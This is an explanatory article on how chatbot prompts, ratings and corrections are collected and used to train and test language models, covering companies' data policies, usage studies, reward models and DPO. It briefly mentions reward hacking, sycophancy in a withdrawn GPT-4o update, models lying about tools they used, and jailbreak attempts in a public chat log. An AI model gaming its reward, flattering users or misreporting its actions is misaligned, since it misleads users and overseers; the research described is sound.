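# How user questions and feedback are used to train and test language models

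## How a conversation can end up in a model or in a test

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Companies that run chatbots keep many of their users' conversations and reuse some of them. According to OpenAI's page *How your data is used to improve model performance* (updated March 2026), the company improves ChatGPT partly by training it further on conversations from users who haven't opted out.

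A prompt is what the user sends to the model, together with the conversation so far, and a response is what the model writes back. Feedback is any reaction to a response. It is explicit if the user gives it on purpose as a rating, for instance by pressing a thumbs-up button, and implicit if a developer has to infer it from what the user does next, such as rephrasing the question, complaining or leaving. How a company can use prompts and feedback depends on how it builds a model and checks it before release.

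### From raw text to a released model

The first stage of building a model is pretraining. The developer runs the model over a very large amount of text, mostly from the web, and adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next word. The result is a base model, which has learned a lot from the text but is poor at answering questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, Lambert (2025) gave the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. Its output began with George W. Bush, then continued with text about an Arizona senator, an executive order on faith-based organizations, a convention on plant varieties and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model that had also gone through the later stages,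 named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

OpenAI described its own version of those later stages in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), after withdrawing an April update of its GPT-4o model for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. The first of these stages is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce given answers word by word. OpenAI uses a broad set of ideal responses, some written by people and some by existing models. The model is still predicting the next word, as Lambert points out, but the text now consists only of questions with good answers. A developer therefore needs the full text of a good response for every prompt, which an ordinary chat often doesn't contain.

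In reinforcement learning, the model gets a prompt but no answer to copy. It writes responses, each response receives a score, and the update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The developer therefore needs prompts and a source of scores. OpenAI combines several sources, which cover whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The weight given to each source shapes the resulting model, and OpenAI says the weights are difficult to choose.

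Developers often train a language model using scores from a reward model, which is usually a language model that the developer has trained further on preference comparisons. Each comparison records which of two responses to the same prompt a person judged better. From many comparisons, the reward model learns to give any new response a single score that predicts how people would judge it. Because the score is only a prediction, training can raise it without improving what it was meant to measure, which is called reward hacking.

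A verifiable reward comes from a program that either compares the model's result with a reference answer, which someone has chosen in advance as correct or good, or runs the model's code against software tests. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which part of the score is for the right format and part for the right answer.

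An LLM judge is a language model that grades or compares responses in place of a person. *Reinforcement Learning Optimization for Large-Scale Learning* (2025) notes that developers use one when correctness is hard to check with rules. The judge may receive scoring criteria and, if one exists, the reference answer.

Then comes evaluation. OpenAI described four sorts of check on a candidate model:

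- Offline evaluations run the model on fixed sets of prompts about mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. A fixed set of prompts with a scoring rule, used to compare models, is a benchmark.
- In spot checks, experienced staff talk to the model at length and judge whether it behaves well. Inside the company these go by the name of "vibe checks".
- Safety evaluations mostly look for direct harm that a malicious user could do with the model, and also cover high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health.
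- A small A/B test assigns some users at random to the new version and compares their behaviour with that of users on the old one. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between responses side by side, and patterns of use.

### One conversation about tax

Suppose a country charges no income tax on the first 10,000 of annual earnings and 20 per cent on the rest. A user names the country and asks a chatbot what she owes on last year's income of 40,000. The model answers 8,000 because it has applied the 20 per cent rate to the whole income. She presses thumbs-down and types that the first 10,000 is tax-free, so the figure should be 6,000. The model apologizes, recalculates and gets 6,000, which she accepts before leaving the conversation.

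A developer can get five things out of this log. The simplest is a training prompt, which is her question without the responses. It shows what a real person wanted to know and how she put it, misspellings included. In reinforcement learning, the model can answer it any number of times. But the prompt is of no use for training until a score or a good response comes from somewhere else. It also lacks any context she did not mention, such as the date of the chat, without which "last year" is ambiguous, or a second job she may have.

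The thumbs-down records a negative rating of the response that gave 8,000. OpenAI trains its models partly on such ratings, according to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In the company's experience, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but the rating doesn't show what. Here the problem was the figure, but she could have given the same rating to a long-winded response, or to a correct tax bill that she did not want to hear about. When a user presses the button, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation even if the user has opted out, according to its help-centre page *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, likewise stores the entire conversation.

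Since she rejected one response and accepted another, the developer can also record a preference comparison in which 6,000 beats 8,000. This gives more information than the thumbs-down because it includes a better response, but it is partly guesswork. On a vote-based leaderboard, which ranks models using many users' preference comparisons, people see two responses and choose one. The tax user never made such a choice, and she may have left because she was satisfied or because she had given up. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), which has a small language model learn from users' reactions, does not count silence, settling or moving on without a word as a clear verdict.

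The two responses also answer different prompts, since the model wrote the second one with her correction in view. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) collected logged conversations in which users had reacted badly to a response, and used a reward model to score that response against the one that followed the complaint. In logs from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models, the later response won 58 per cent of the time when the reward model was given the complaint, but only 25 per cent when it was given the original question alone. In WildChat, a collection of everyday chats with GPT models, the later response won 74 per cent of the time when the complaint was included. These rates probably do not carry over to current chatbots, because most of the models were weak by the standards of 2026 and a reward model can misjudge responses. The drop from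 58 to 25 per cent is harder to dismiss, and it indicates that which response counts as better depends a good deal on the prompt it is judged against.

If her correction is right, it can serve as a reference answer. A program can then check any later response to the same question against the figure of 6,000, which gives the training prompt a verifiable reward. The figure alone is not enough for supervised fine-tuning, so the developer would have to use the model's second response or have someone write a better one. Nothing in the correction shows that it is true, so somebody has to check the figure against the tax rules. If she had misread them, a compliant model would have adopted her mistake, she would have left satisfied, and the log would look the same.

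A correction can also be right for one user but wrong for others who ask the same question. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later objects that it should be vegan. The objection is reasonable, but it shouldn't apply to everyone who asks about pasta. In the study, a language model judged whether critical feedback from real conversations should apply to all future users with the same question, and found that 47.9 per cent of it should. A human reviewer marked 86.1 per cent of a sample of 165 verdicts as correct, so the share is approximate, but it suggests that about half of such feedback is of no use as a general standard. The tax correction is useful as a general standard because everyone in the country has the same allowance. It would not be if she had instead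 claimed an extra allowance for blindness that she had not mentioned before.

Finally, the conversation can become a test item, which is a prompt with a rule for scoring a new model's response. If the developer has verified the 6,000, the rule is to look for that figure. But a test doesn't require her correction, or even her thumbs-down. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method in which the company takes a recent conversation, removes the old model's response and has the candidate model write a new one at the same point. It then searches the new responses for undesirable behaviour, such as a model lying about the tools it has used. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 in this way, after automatically removing account-linked identifiers and other identifiable information. Its predictions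 of how often 20 types of bad behaviour would occur after release were typically off by a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000, the estimate would be 15 or about 7.

A test item of this sort preserves a real situation, but how the user would have replied to the new response is unknown, and OpenAI simulates only one response per conversation. A test made only from chats with a thumbs-down would measure how a new model handles the old model's failures rather than how it performs in general use. This is selection bias, in which the recorded cases differ systematically from the cases of interest, and OpenAI replays a representative sample of recent traffic partly to avoid it. The developer also has to decide whether to use the tax question for training or for testing. A model trained on the question may answer it correctly from memory, and its score would then be weak evidence of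 its skill at arithmetic.

### From the log to a later training run

None of this happens during the conversation. The second response was better because her correction had become part of the prompt. The model's parameters did not change, so the next person with the same question may well get 8,000 again. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) starts from the observation that models can often use a follow-up message to correct a response within the conversation, but developers typically discard that information afterwards.

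An experiment by Kleine Buening and colleagues roughly shows the usual route from chat to model. They took about 20,000 logged conversations from WildChat and dropped some 6,000 in which the user had sent only one message. They cut the remaining 14,000 into around 50,000 pieces, each with a prompt, a response and the user's next message, and trained several small open models on them. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the logged responses, so the small models learned from complaints about other models' responses. The researchers also describe a variant that updates a model after each new message, and they used simulated users to test how well such a model adapts to individuals.

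A company's product changes more slowly than that variant. OpenAI takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data before using it. It tests many small adjustments separately, combines them into one updated model and evaluates that model before launch. OpenAI says it made five major updates of this kind to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about the model's first year. If the tax conversation gets through the filters, it might be used months later as one example among a great many, and probably no one could identify its effect.

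Memory features add text to the model's context, which is much simpler than this kind of learning, but people easily confuse the two because a chatbot with memory on seems to have learned something by the next day. Willison (2024), in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, found that the first version gave the model a tool for writing notes, which then appeared as text in its context in later conversations. The newer system described in OpenAI's *Dreaming* summarizes many past chats in the background, but the summary is still added as context for new ones. If the tax user comes back next year, a note about her country's allowance may already be in the prompt. The model may then get the sum right at the first attempt, but her note won't help anyone else who asks the same question.

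She can also delete the note and the chat it came from, and later conversations will no longer draw on it. A trained model has no comparable list of remembered items for her to edit. However, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company may use remembered information as well as chats from personal accounts to improve its models, if the user has left the setting "Improve the model for everyone" switched on.

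## Which questions are collected, and what people ask

### Whose chats companies may train on

OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* states that the "Improve the model for everyone" setting is on by default for personal accounts on the Free, Plus and Pro plans. OpenAI's main American competitors have similar defaults. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) analysed the privacy policies of six developers and found that all six appear to train on users' chats by default. This finding is tentative because the policies often lacked essential information about what the companies do. Four of the six also appear to include children's chats.

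Until August 2025, Anthropic trained on a consumer's chats only if that person had turned the setting on, according to *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025). Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) then required everyone on the Free, Pro and Max plans to decide whether the company could use their chats and coding sessions for training. Existing users had to choose by 8 October, ten days after the original deadline, to keep using Claude. Anthropic presented the change as giving users a choice, while Wheeler called it a move from opt-in to opt-out because Anthropic may now use the chats unless the user turns the setting off. If users agree, Anthropic keeps their data for five years instead of 30 days. The new terms apply only to new chats and to old ones that the user resumes.

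Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) describes a setting called Keep Activity, which is on by default, according to Engadget's *How to stop AI companies from training on your data*. Microsoft's privacy FAQ for its Copilot chatbot has similar terms.

| Company | Training on consumer chats | How long it keeps them | Accounts it leaves out or treats differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | On by default, with an opt-out | Saved chats stay until the user deletes them; temporary chats up to 30 days | Business, Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and API |
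| Anthropic | On unless the user disables it; new users choose at sign-up | Up to five years if on, 30 days if off | Work, government, education and API |
| Google | On by default, with an opt-out | 18 months unless the user changes it; up to three years for chats that staff have reviewed | Work and school accounts may have other terms |
| Microsoft | On by default, with an opt-out | 18 months | Organizational accounts, signed-out users, under-18s and six countries |

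Engadget also reports that Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, trains by default on conversations and public posts, though users can opt out. Meta gives users in the United States no way to opt out, but people in Britain and the European Union can object through a form.

Switching the setting off doesn't keep every later conversation out, mainly because users can still rate conversations. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company may train on a conversation that an opted-out user has rated, after separating it from the user's ID. OpenAI may also train on rated conversations. If a Gemini user has turned Keep Activity off and then sends feedback, Google collects the last 24 hours of that person's chats as context, including any uploaded files. A complaint about a tax calculation could therefore bring in an unrelated conversation from the same morning.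 For at least some versions of Copilot, Microsoft does not train the underlying models on feedback.

Companies may also collect training data through safety work. Anthropic may use conversations flagged by its systems to train models that detect misuse, regardless of the user's choice about training. OpenAI may train on sessions in Daybreak, its access programme for sensitive cybersecurity work, even when the general training setting is off.

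The companies also differ in how they treat older chats when a user opts out. OpenAI and Microsoft promise to keep future conversations out of training. Anthropic extends the promise to earlier ones, according to its *How long do you store my data?*, but it doesn't remove them from training runs already under way or from finished models.

The default is reversed for business customers. OpenAI and Anthropic don't train on their conversations unless the customers choose to share them. But the business version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* has the same exception for ratings, so an employee who rates a response can make a work conversation available for training unless the organization's administrator has disabled ratings.

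### From stored chats to usable prompts

Developers with permission to use a chat still have to decide whether it is worth using and how to use it. Companies document the removal of personal details far better than any other part of this process. Microsoft gives the most specific list. It removes names, phone numbers, addresses and account identifiers from conversations, strips metadata from uploaded files and blurs faces in images. Anthropic uses automated tools to filter or obscure sensitive data. Google disconnects chats from users' accounts before sending them to outside reviewers.

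*Trust No Bot* (2024) looked for personal disclosures in WildChat and found that the usual categories of identifying information miss many sensitive topics. For example, one user had pasted in material for a recommendation letter, including the courses the student had taken and a mark of 76. A filter could remove every name and still leave those details in place.

OpenAI can sort chats by topic without anyone reading them. Its research teams have a classifier that identifies what kind of help a user wants, and Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) adapted it in *How People Use ChatGPT* to label messages with 24 categories. OpenAI doesn't say in its help pages whether it also picks training prompts this way.

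Commercial developers probably remove duplicate questions and sort questions by difficulty. This is an inference from how researchers handle open data, but there are strong reasons for doing both. A thousand near-identical questions about the same tax allowance teach a model little more than a handful would, and a test becomes less reliable if it includes copies of training questions. Difficulty matters in reinforcement learning because the model learns from differences in score. If it answers a question eight times and is right every time, or wrong every time, all eight responses score the same and the update has no basis for favouring one over another. Among the published ways to grade prompts, Liu and colleagues scored logged prompts with a rubric that covers seven aspects of quality.

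Removing duplicates reduces the weight of the questions people ask most, and a difficulty filter drops easy questions even if most users ask them. A training set can therefore differ a lot, by design, from the user questions it was drawn from.

The mix of questions also depends on when they are collected. Anthropic (2026) examined use hour by hour for the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. On 14 April, the day before the US tax filing deadline, the share of conversations about tax was eight times that of an average day in May. A developer who took all its training prompts from that week would train its model on an unusually large share of tax questions. Earlier editions of the index each used seven days of data, but Anthropic now samples continuously.

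The last step is for companies to send each conversation to training or testing. OpenAI says it will use data that API customers volunteer for both. Google's reviewers judge whether a response was inaccurate, harmful or otherwise poor and suggest a better one, so a single chat can yield both a grade and a written answer for a model to imitate. Outsiders mostly have to infer how companies divide ordinary consumer chats between the two uses.

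### What people ask ChatGPT and Claude

Chatterji and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, sampled about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and took one message from each. A tool removed personal information, and a language model then assigned each message to a category, using up to ten earlier messages as context. Context is essential because some messages are unclear without it. One of the team's invented examples is "10 more", sent after a request for cultural activities to do with teenagers. No researcher read any of the users' messages. To check the classifiers, the team compared their results with human judgements of WildChat conversations, so the check is reliable only to the extent that those conversations resemble the ones in the ChatGPT sample.

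The shares of the main topics moved a good deal in one year:

| Topic | What it includes | July 2024 | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | Tutoring, how-to advice, health, ideas | 29% | 29% |
| Writing | Editing, drafting, translation, summaries | 36% | 24% |
| Seeking information | Facts, products, recipes | 14% | 24% |
| Technical help | Programming, mathematics, data analysis | 12% | 5% |
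| Multimedia | Making and analysing images | 2% | 7% |

Over the whole period, requests for tutoring or teaching made up about 10 per cent of messages and programming only 4.2 per cent. About two-thirds of the writing requests asked ChatGPT to change text that the user had supplied in the prompt. The researchers also sorted messages by what the user wanted. Users asked for information or advice in 49 per cent of messages, asked the model to produce something in 40 per cent, and expressed a view or feeling without requesting anything in the other 11 per cent. The share of messages unrelated to paid work rose from 53 per cent in June 2024 to 73 per cent in June 2025.

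In its June 2026 index, Anthropic classified conversations with Claude by what Claude produced. The most common outputs were explanations (17 per cent), documents and reports (15 per cent) and guidance (11 per cent). Code and other technical work accounted for about a sixth. Personal use made up around 35 per cent of conversations on weekdays and just under half at weekends. In the January 2026 edition, Anthropic counted more than 3,000 different work tasks, but the ten most common made up 24 per cent of the conversations it sampled. Most of the leading tasks involved coding.

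Chatterji and colleagues compare a coding share of 4.2 per cent for ChatGPT with 33 per cent for Claude. The gap is partly due to the Claude figure covering only work-related conversations. They also attribute it to the two products having different users. They suggest that ChatGPT's share of technical questions fell because people now use OpenAI's models through coding tools. Anthropic has seen the same shift and warns that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI. A company that trained only on chats would therefore miss a lot of the programming its models do.

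Broad categories can hide what people want. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) found this in *How People Use ChatGPT*, which shares its main title with OpenAI's study but uses data from outside the company. They paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories, 202,590 conversations in all. Under OpenAI's 24 categories, a question about symptoms and one about religious practice could both count as practical guidance. They then grouped each country's conversations by similarity, without fixed categories, and found translation between Urdu and English in Pakistan, current affairs in Nigeria, and religious questions in both countries. The donors came from a site for paid online microtasks and two-thirds were men, so the results describe a young, digitally skilled group rather than four national populations.

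### Two public logs, collected in different ways

Outside researchers can't use AI companies' logs, so many rely on two public collections of roughly a million conversations each. WildChat came from a free chatbot whose users agreed to share their conversations in return for access. LMSYS-Chat-1M came from Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing chatbots.

What people ask a model depends a good deal on why they are using it. Liu and colleagues describe WildChat as closer to real needs than LMSYS-Chat-1M, with longer conversations and more complex instructions. WildChat's prompts also scored higher on the quality rubric. LMSYS-Chat-1M has more edge cases and more tasks that are poorly defined, which makes sense for people testing a model, who may type a riddle or a trick question just to see how it responds. Such prompts may help a developer find where a model fails, but they are a poor guide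 to what it should be trained on for everyday use.

WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M differ most in the quality of prompts that led to praise from users. These prompts had the highest average quality of any group in WildChat, possibly because people were pleased to see a difficult, specific request handled well, but the lowest in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Liu and colleagues read the LMSYS-Chat-1M prompts and found that many came from jailbreaking attempts, in which users try to get a model to ignore its safety rules. The users were praising the model to encourage it. Keeping only conversations with happy users would therefore select good material from WildChat but some of the worst from LMSYS-Chat-1M.

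WildChat is also unrepresentative of ordinary ChatGPT users. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that people had to seek out an unusual interface to appear in it, which favours the technically minded. People with something private to ask may also be put off because their chats are logged in exchange for free access.

### Do logged questions represent what people need?

Even a very large chatbot log records, at best, what some people asked one product at one time. This differs from what people need from a chatbot for several reasons.

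Some people never use the product. ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users in July 2025 were about 10 per cent of the world's adults. Soon after launch, about 80 per cent of its active users with gendered first names had typically masculine ones, but by June 2025 this had fallen to 48 per cent. Adults under 26 sent nearly half of all messages from adult users. In a survey of people who use Anthropic's Claude, roughly 30 per cent of respondents had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4 per cent of American workers. Construction, transport and food service were underrepresented in both the survey and Claude sessions.

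Heavy users also count for more in a log that gives every conversation equal weight. Among Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's donors, a quarter had 15 conversations or fewer and another quarter had at least 193, so a log of their conversations mostly reflects the second group.

Some people who use the product are also missing from the log. Chatterji and colleagues left out users who had opted out of training, those who gave their age as under 18, anyone not logged in, and deleted conversations. If a fraction *m* of all questions is missing, and health questions make up a share *a* of the logged questions and *b* of the missing ones, the true share is *a* + *m*(*b* − *a*). For example, if a fifth of questions are missing and health accounts for 5 per cent of the logged questions but 15 per cent of the missing ones, the true share is 7 per cent. A company can count the missing conversations, but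 it can't learn *b* from the ones it collected.

*b* may well be higher for private matters, because people can opt out for a single conversation by opening a temporary chat. But many sensitive questions are probably still collected. In the survey for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 47 per cent of respondents had used ChatGPT for health advice, 35 per cent for personal finances and 27 per cent for mental health support, although they had clear reservations about privacy. Those figures don't show how many had left training switched on.

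Company policy can exclude whole populations from training data. Microsoft doesn't train on Copilot conversations from Brazil, China (apart from Hong Kong), Israel, Nigeria, South Korea or Vietnam. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found local uses that global categories had hidden in four countries, two of which are on this list. Companies also mostly exclude business accounts, which probably leaves a large gap in the data on professional work.

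Logs lack the tasks that people have learned not to try, and this gap is the hardest to measure. Someone who once got a wrong answer about a bus timetable may never ask again, so the log then shows little demand for timetables. The evidence for this is indirect. Chatterji and colleagues found that daily messages per active user had grown within every group of users who signed up at the same time. They attribute this partly to better models and partly to people gradually finding new uses for abilities the models already had. If the second explanation is right, earlier logs lacked tasks that people would have wanted and the model could have done.

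In Anthropic's survey of Claude users, managers made up 23 per cent of respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4 per cent of sessions. Many respondents named judgement and management as things AI lacks, so managers may be avoiding tasks they expect Claude to do badly. They may equally not want to hand over that part of the job, or may have more writing and analysis to delegate. The numbers don't distinguish between these explanations.

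The wording of a prompt can also obscure what the user needs. Liu and colleagues note that user queries are often ambiguous and leave out information the model needs. A request to "make it better" could be about tone, length or grammar. People also repeat themselves when an answer fails. If one user gets a recipe on the first attempt and another rephrases a visa question four times, counting messages makes demand for visa advice look five times as high as demand for recipes. Taking one message per conversation, as Chatterji and colleagues did, removes that effect unless the second user opens a new chat for each attempt.

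People's questions change when the model does, so a developer who trains a new model on last year's questions is partly preparing it for the way people used an older one. The share of ChatGPT requests involving multimedia jumped in April 2025 after OpenAI released new image generation, and although the spike faded, the share stayed well above its old level. Logs from 2024 could not have shown how many people would want images once the chatbot made better ones. The form of the requests changes as well. According to Anthropic's June 2026 index, a typical conversation that produces a blog post in Claude's chat products takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session for the same job in Claude Code, its tool for longer autonomous tasks, contains a single human prompt.

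These objections are serious, but without logs people often have to guess how models are used, and their guesses have been poor. An analysis of online posts and articles had put therapy and companionship first among the uses of generative AI, but Chatterji and colleagues found that relationships and personal reflection made up only 1.9 per cent of ChatGPT messages. Economists had concentrated on paid work, which turned out to be the smaller part of consumer use. Few test writers in California seem likely to have thought of the mix of Urdu translation and religious questions that the Pakistani donors brought to ChatGPT. Real prompts are good evidence that a task exists, even when their frequency is a bad estimate of how much it matters, so developers have reason to build tests from them.

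Reweighting can correct some of the frequencies. Each group in the log gets a weight equal to its share of the population of interest divided by its share of the log. In a log with the occupational mix of Anthropic's survey, computing and mathematical workers are 30 per cent of users but 4 per cent of the workforce, so their questions get a weight of 4/30, or about 0.13, and everyone else's get 96/70, or about 1.37. If half of the first group's questions and a tenth of the second group's were about code, code would make up 22 per cent of the raw log but about 12 per cent after reweighting. Chatterji and colleagues use a simpler method, weighting their sample so that each day counts in proportion to the messages people sent. This accurately represents ChatGPT's traffic, but heavy users still count for more.

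Weighting users by group works only if the developer knows which group each user belongs to. OpenAI could obtain occupations for about 130,000 users, from public sources and through an outside vendor, and the researchers warn that this subset may not be representative. The method also assumes that the people in the log resemble the rest of their group. The builders who use Claude may be the ones who run their own firms and ask about invoices, so giving them more weight would not show what a labourer on a building site would ask. When a group has few users in the log, a large weight can make a few unusual conversations represent millions of people.

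Reweighting can't represent a group with no conversations in the log, because calculating the group's weight would require dividing by zero. For example, Microsoft can't reweight its training data to include Nigerian users, whatever it knows about Nigeria's population. Reweighting also can't add a question that nobody asked, because multiplying its count of zero by any weight still gives zero.

A developer has to look for those questions outside the log, for example by asking people about their work and comparing the answers with what they ask the chatbot. Anthropic partly did this in a survey of about 9,700 people, linking each person's answers to a sample of up to 20 of their sessions. It also asked them what share of their work AI could do on its own now and in a year. But everyone surveyed already used Claude and had at least five sessions in the few weeks covered, so the survey leaves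 out people who tried the chatbot once and gave up.

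## What a preference comparison records

Suppose a developer shows someone the tax question from earlier with two answers, 8,000 and 6,000, and she picks 6,000. The preference comparison consists of the question, both answers and her pick. The standard training method doesn't use anything else, such as how sure she was or what she knows about tax.

Developers often collect comparisons in batches. To train InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model built to follow instructions, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had raters rank four to nine responses to the same prompt (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). A ranking of *K* responses contains *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, so each ranking yields 6 to 36 comparisons. These pairs overlap a good deal, and when the team shuffled them into one dataset, the reward model fitted the training examples too closely and judged new ones worse.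 The team therefore trained on all the pairs from a prompt together.

### From choices to scores

To turn choices into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that long predates chatbots. It assumes that each response has a hidden score *r*, and that the chance of a person preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

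The sigmoid function converts any difference between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the probability that a person picks A is 0.69.

Developers typically build the reward model by replacing a language model's final layer with one that outputs a single number. Training reduces the reward model's loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's choice. With scores of 1.2 for A and 0.4 for B, the loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37 if the person chose A, and −ln 0.31 = 1.17 if she chose B.

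The loss also determines how much each choice changes the gap between the scores. At a gap of 0.8, a vote for A widens the gap with a push of 0.31 and a vote for B narrows it with a push of 0.69, because the update is larger when the model gave the choice a lower probability. If 69 out of 100 people choose A, the pushes cancel (69 × 0.31 = 31 × 0.69) and the gap settles at 0.8, so the gap reflects the share of people who preferred A.

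A reward model also has to score responses that nobody has compared, and it uses the same parameters for every response. Sharing parameters can cause errors even on pairs in the training data. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof that a simple reward model, which scores a response as a weighted sum of fixed features with learned weights, can rank two responses in the wrong order even when every rater agreed on which was better. This can happen because the weights that best fit all the other comparisons may be wrong for that pair.

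### From scores to a changed model

The developer then trains the language model to write responses that score well without moving too far from where it started. In the notation of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives response *y* to prompt *x*, and π_ref(y|x) is the same probability for the starting model, normally the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning looks for the model that maximizes the average, over prompts and over the responses it writes, of

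r(x, y) − β × log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalized. When β is 0.1, the penalty for a response that the new model is four times as likely to write as the old one is 0.1 × ln 4, or about 0.14 points. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for responses similar to those it learned from, and without a penalty the language model may give the same few high-scoring responses every time.

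This objective has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. A gap of 0.8 between two scores multiplies the odds of A over B by about 2.2 if β is 1, but by almost 3,000 if β is 0.1. Halpern and colleagues point out that with a weak penalty (a small β), small errors in the scores can become large changes in what the model writes.

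Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over every possible response. Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets round this by solving the equation for the score instead:

r(x, y) = β × log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β × log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Both scores contain the same Z(x) term, so it cancels, leaving only probabilities that the language model and its starting version already provide. Rafailov and colleagues put that difference into the loss from the previous section and trained the language model on it directly. Each update makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one, and the update is larger when the scores rank the two in the wrong order. At the start the two versions are identical, so the predicted probability of the recorded preference is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the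 chosen response becomes twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, with β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.63.

DPO therefore needs no separate reward model, and the language model doesn't have to write new responses during training. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, small by current standards, it did at least as well as the longer procedure on summarizing and simple dialogue. But DPO learns from the same comparisons under the same assumptions about how people choose, so it can't recover anything the comparisons leave out.

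### Two bad answers can look like two good ones

Adding the same constant to both scores does not change the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives. Scores of 1.2 and 0.4 give a probability of 0.69, as do 101.2 and 100.4, or −8.8 and −9.6. The correct answer to the tax question is 6,000. If a rater compares answers of 8,000 and 9,000 and picks 8,000 because it is closer, the developer gets the same kind of record as when a rater picks the better explained of two correct answers.

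Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding a constant to the scores, even a different one for each prompt, doesn't change which model is best under the penalized objective used in reinforcement learning. The model only has to choose among responses to the same prompt, and adding the same constant to all their scores doesn't change their ranking. The constant does matter when a developer treats the score as a grade. A medical answer that scores 2 isn't necessarily more reliable than a recipe that scores 1, and no cut-off is certain to separate acceptable responses from unacceptable ones.

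For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues shifted all the scores by the same amount so that responses written by their raters averaged zero. This makes the scores easier to interpret, but it can't correct errors that differ from prompt to prompt.

### Mild and strong preferences count the same

Suppose 60 per cent of users gain 1 unit of benefit if the chatbot gives response A rather than B, while the other 40 per cent lose 5 units. If everyone picks the response that is better for them, A wins by 60 to 40. Yet giving everyone A rather than B lowers average welfare by 1.4 units (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4). A reward model trained on these votes would score A higher by 0.41, and training the chatbot on those scores would make A more common.

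*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a company that builds a chatbot to help American school students apply to college. The company asks its mostly well-off customers whether they like to see information about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students from low-income families. Most prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but some poorer students miss information they need to work out how to pay for college. The paper calls family income hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input.

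They prove that no method can always recover the order of average benefit from this kind of data, even with unlimited comparisons. The recovered order is correct if the variation between people is random and follows the same pattern for every response. This assumption is reasonable for lapses of attention, but not for the grant, where people disagree about one particular piece of content.

People do not always pick what is better for them, and their inconsistency can be informative. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) assume that each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with each option's benefit to her as its score. If a developer could ask one person about the same pair many times, the share of times she chose A would show how strongly she felt. In the example above, users who gain 1 unit from A would choose it 73 per cent of the time, and users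 who lose 5 would choose it less than 1 per cent of the time. A would then get only 44 per cent of the votes and correctly lose.

But this correction is unreliable. If the groups were 70 and 30 per cent, A would win with 51 per cent of the votes although average welfare would still fall by 0.8 units. The sigmoid is nearly flat at the extremes, so someone who loses 50 units votes against A only slightly more consistently than someone who loses 5. Gölz and colleagues calculate how much this can reduce the average benefit when each user gives one comparison. Suppose someone facing the largest possible difference between two responses picks the better one 99.3 per cent of the time. Then, for any training method, there is some population for which the best achievable average benefit is about two and a half times what the method delivers. Real populations may be much easier to serve than this worst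 case.

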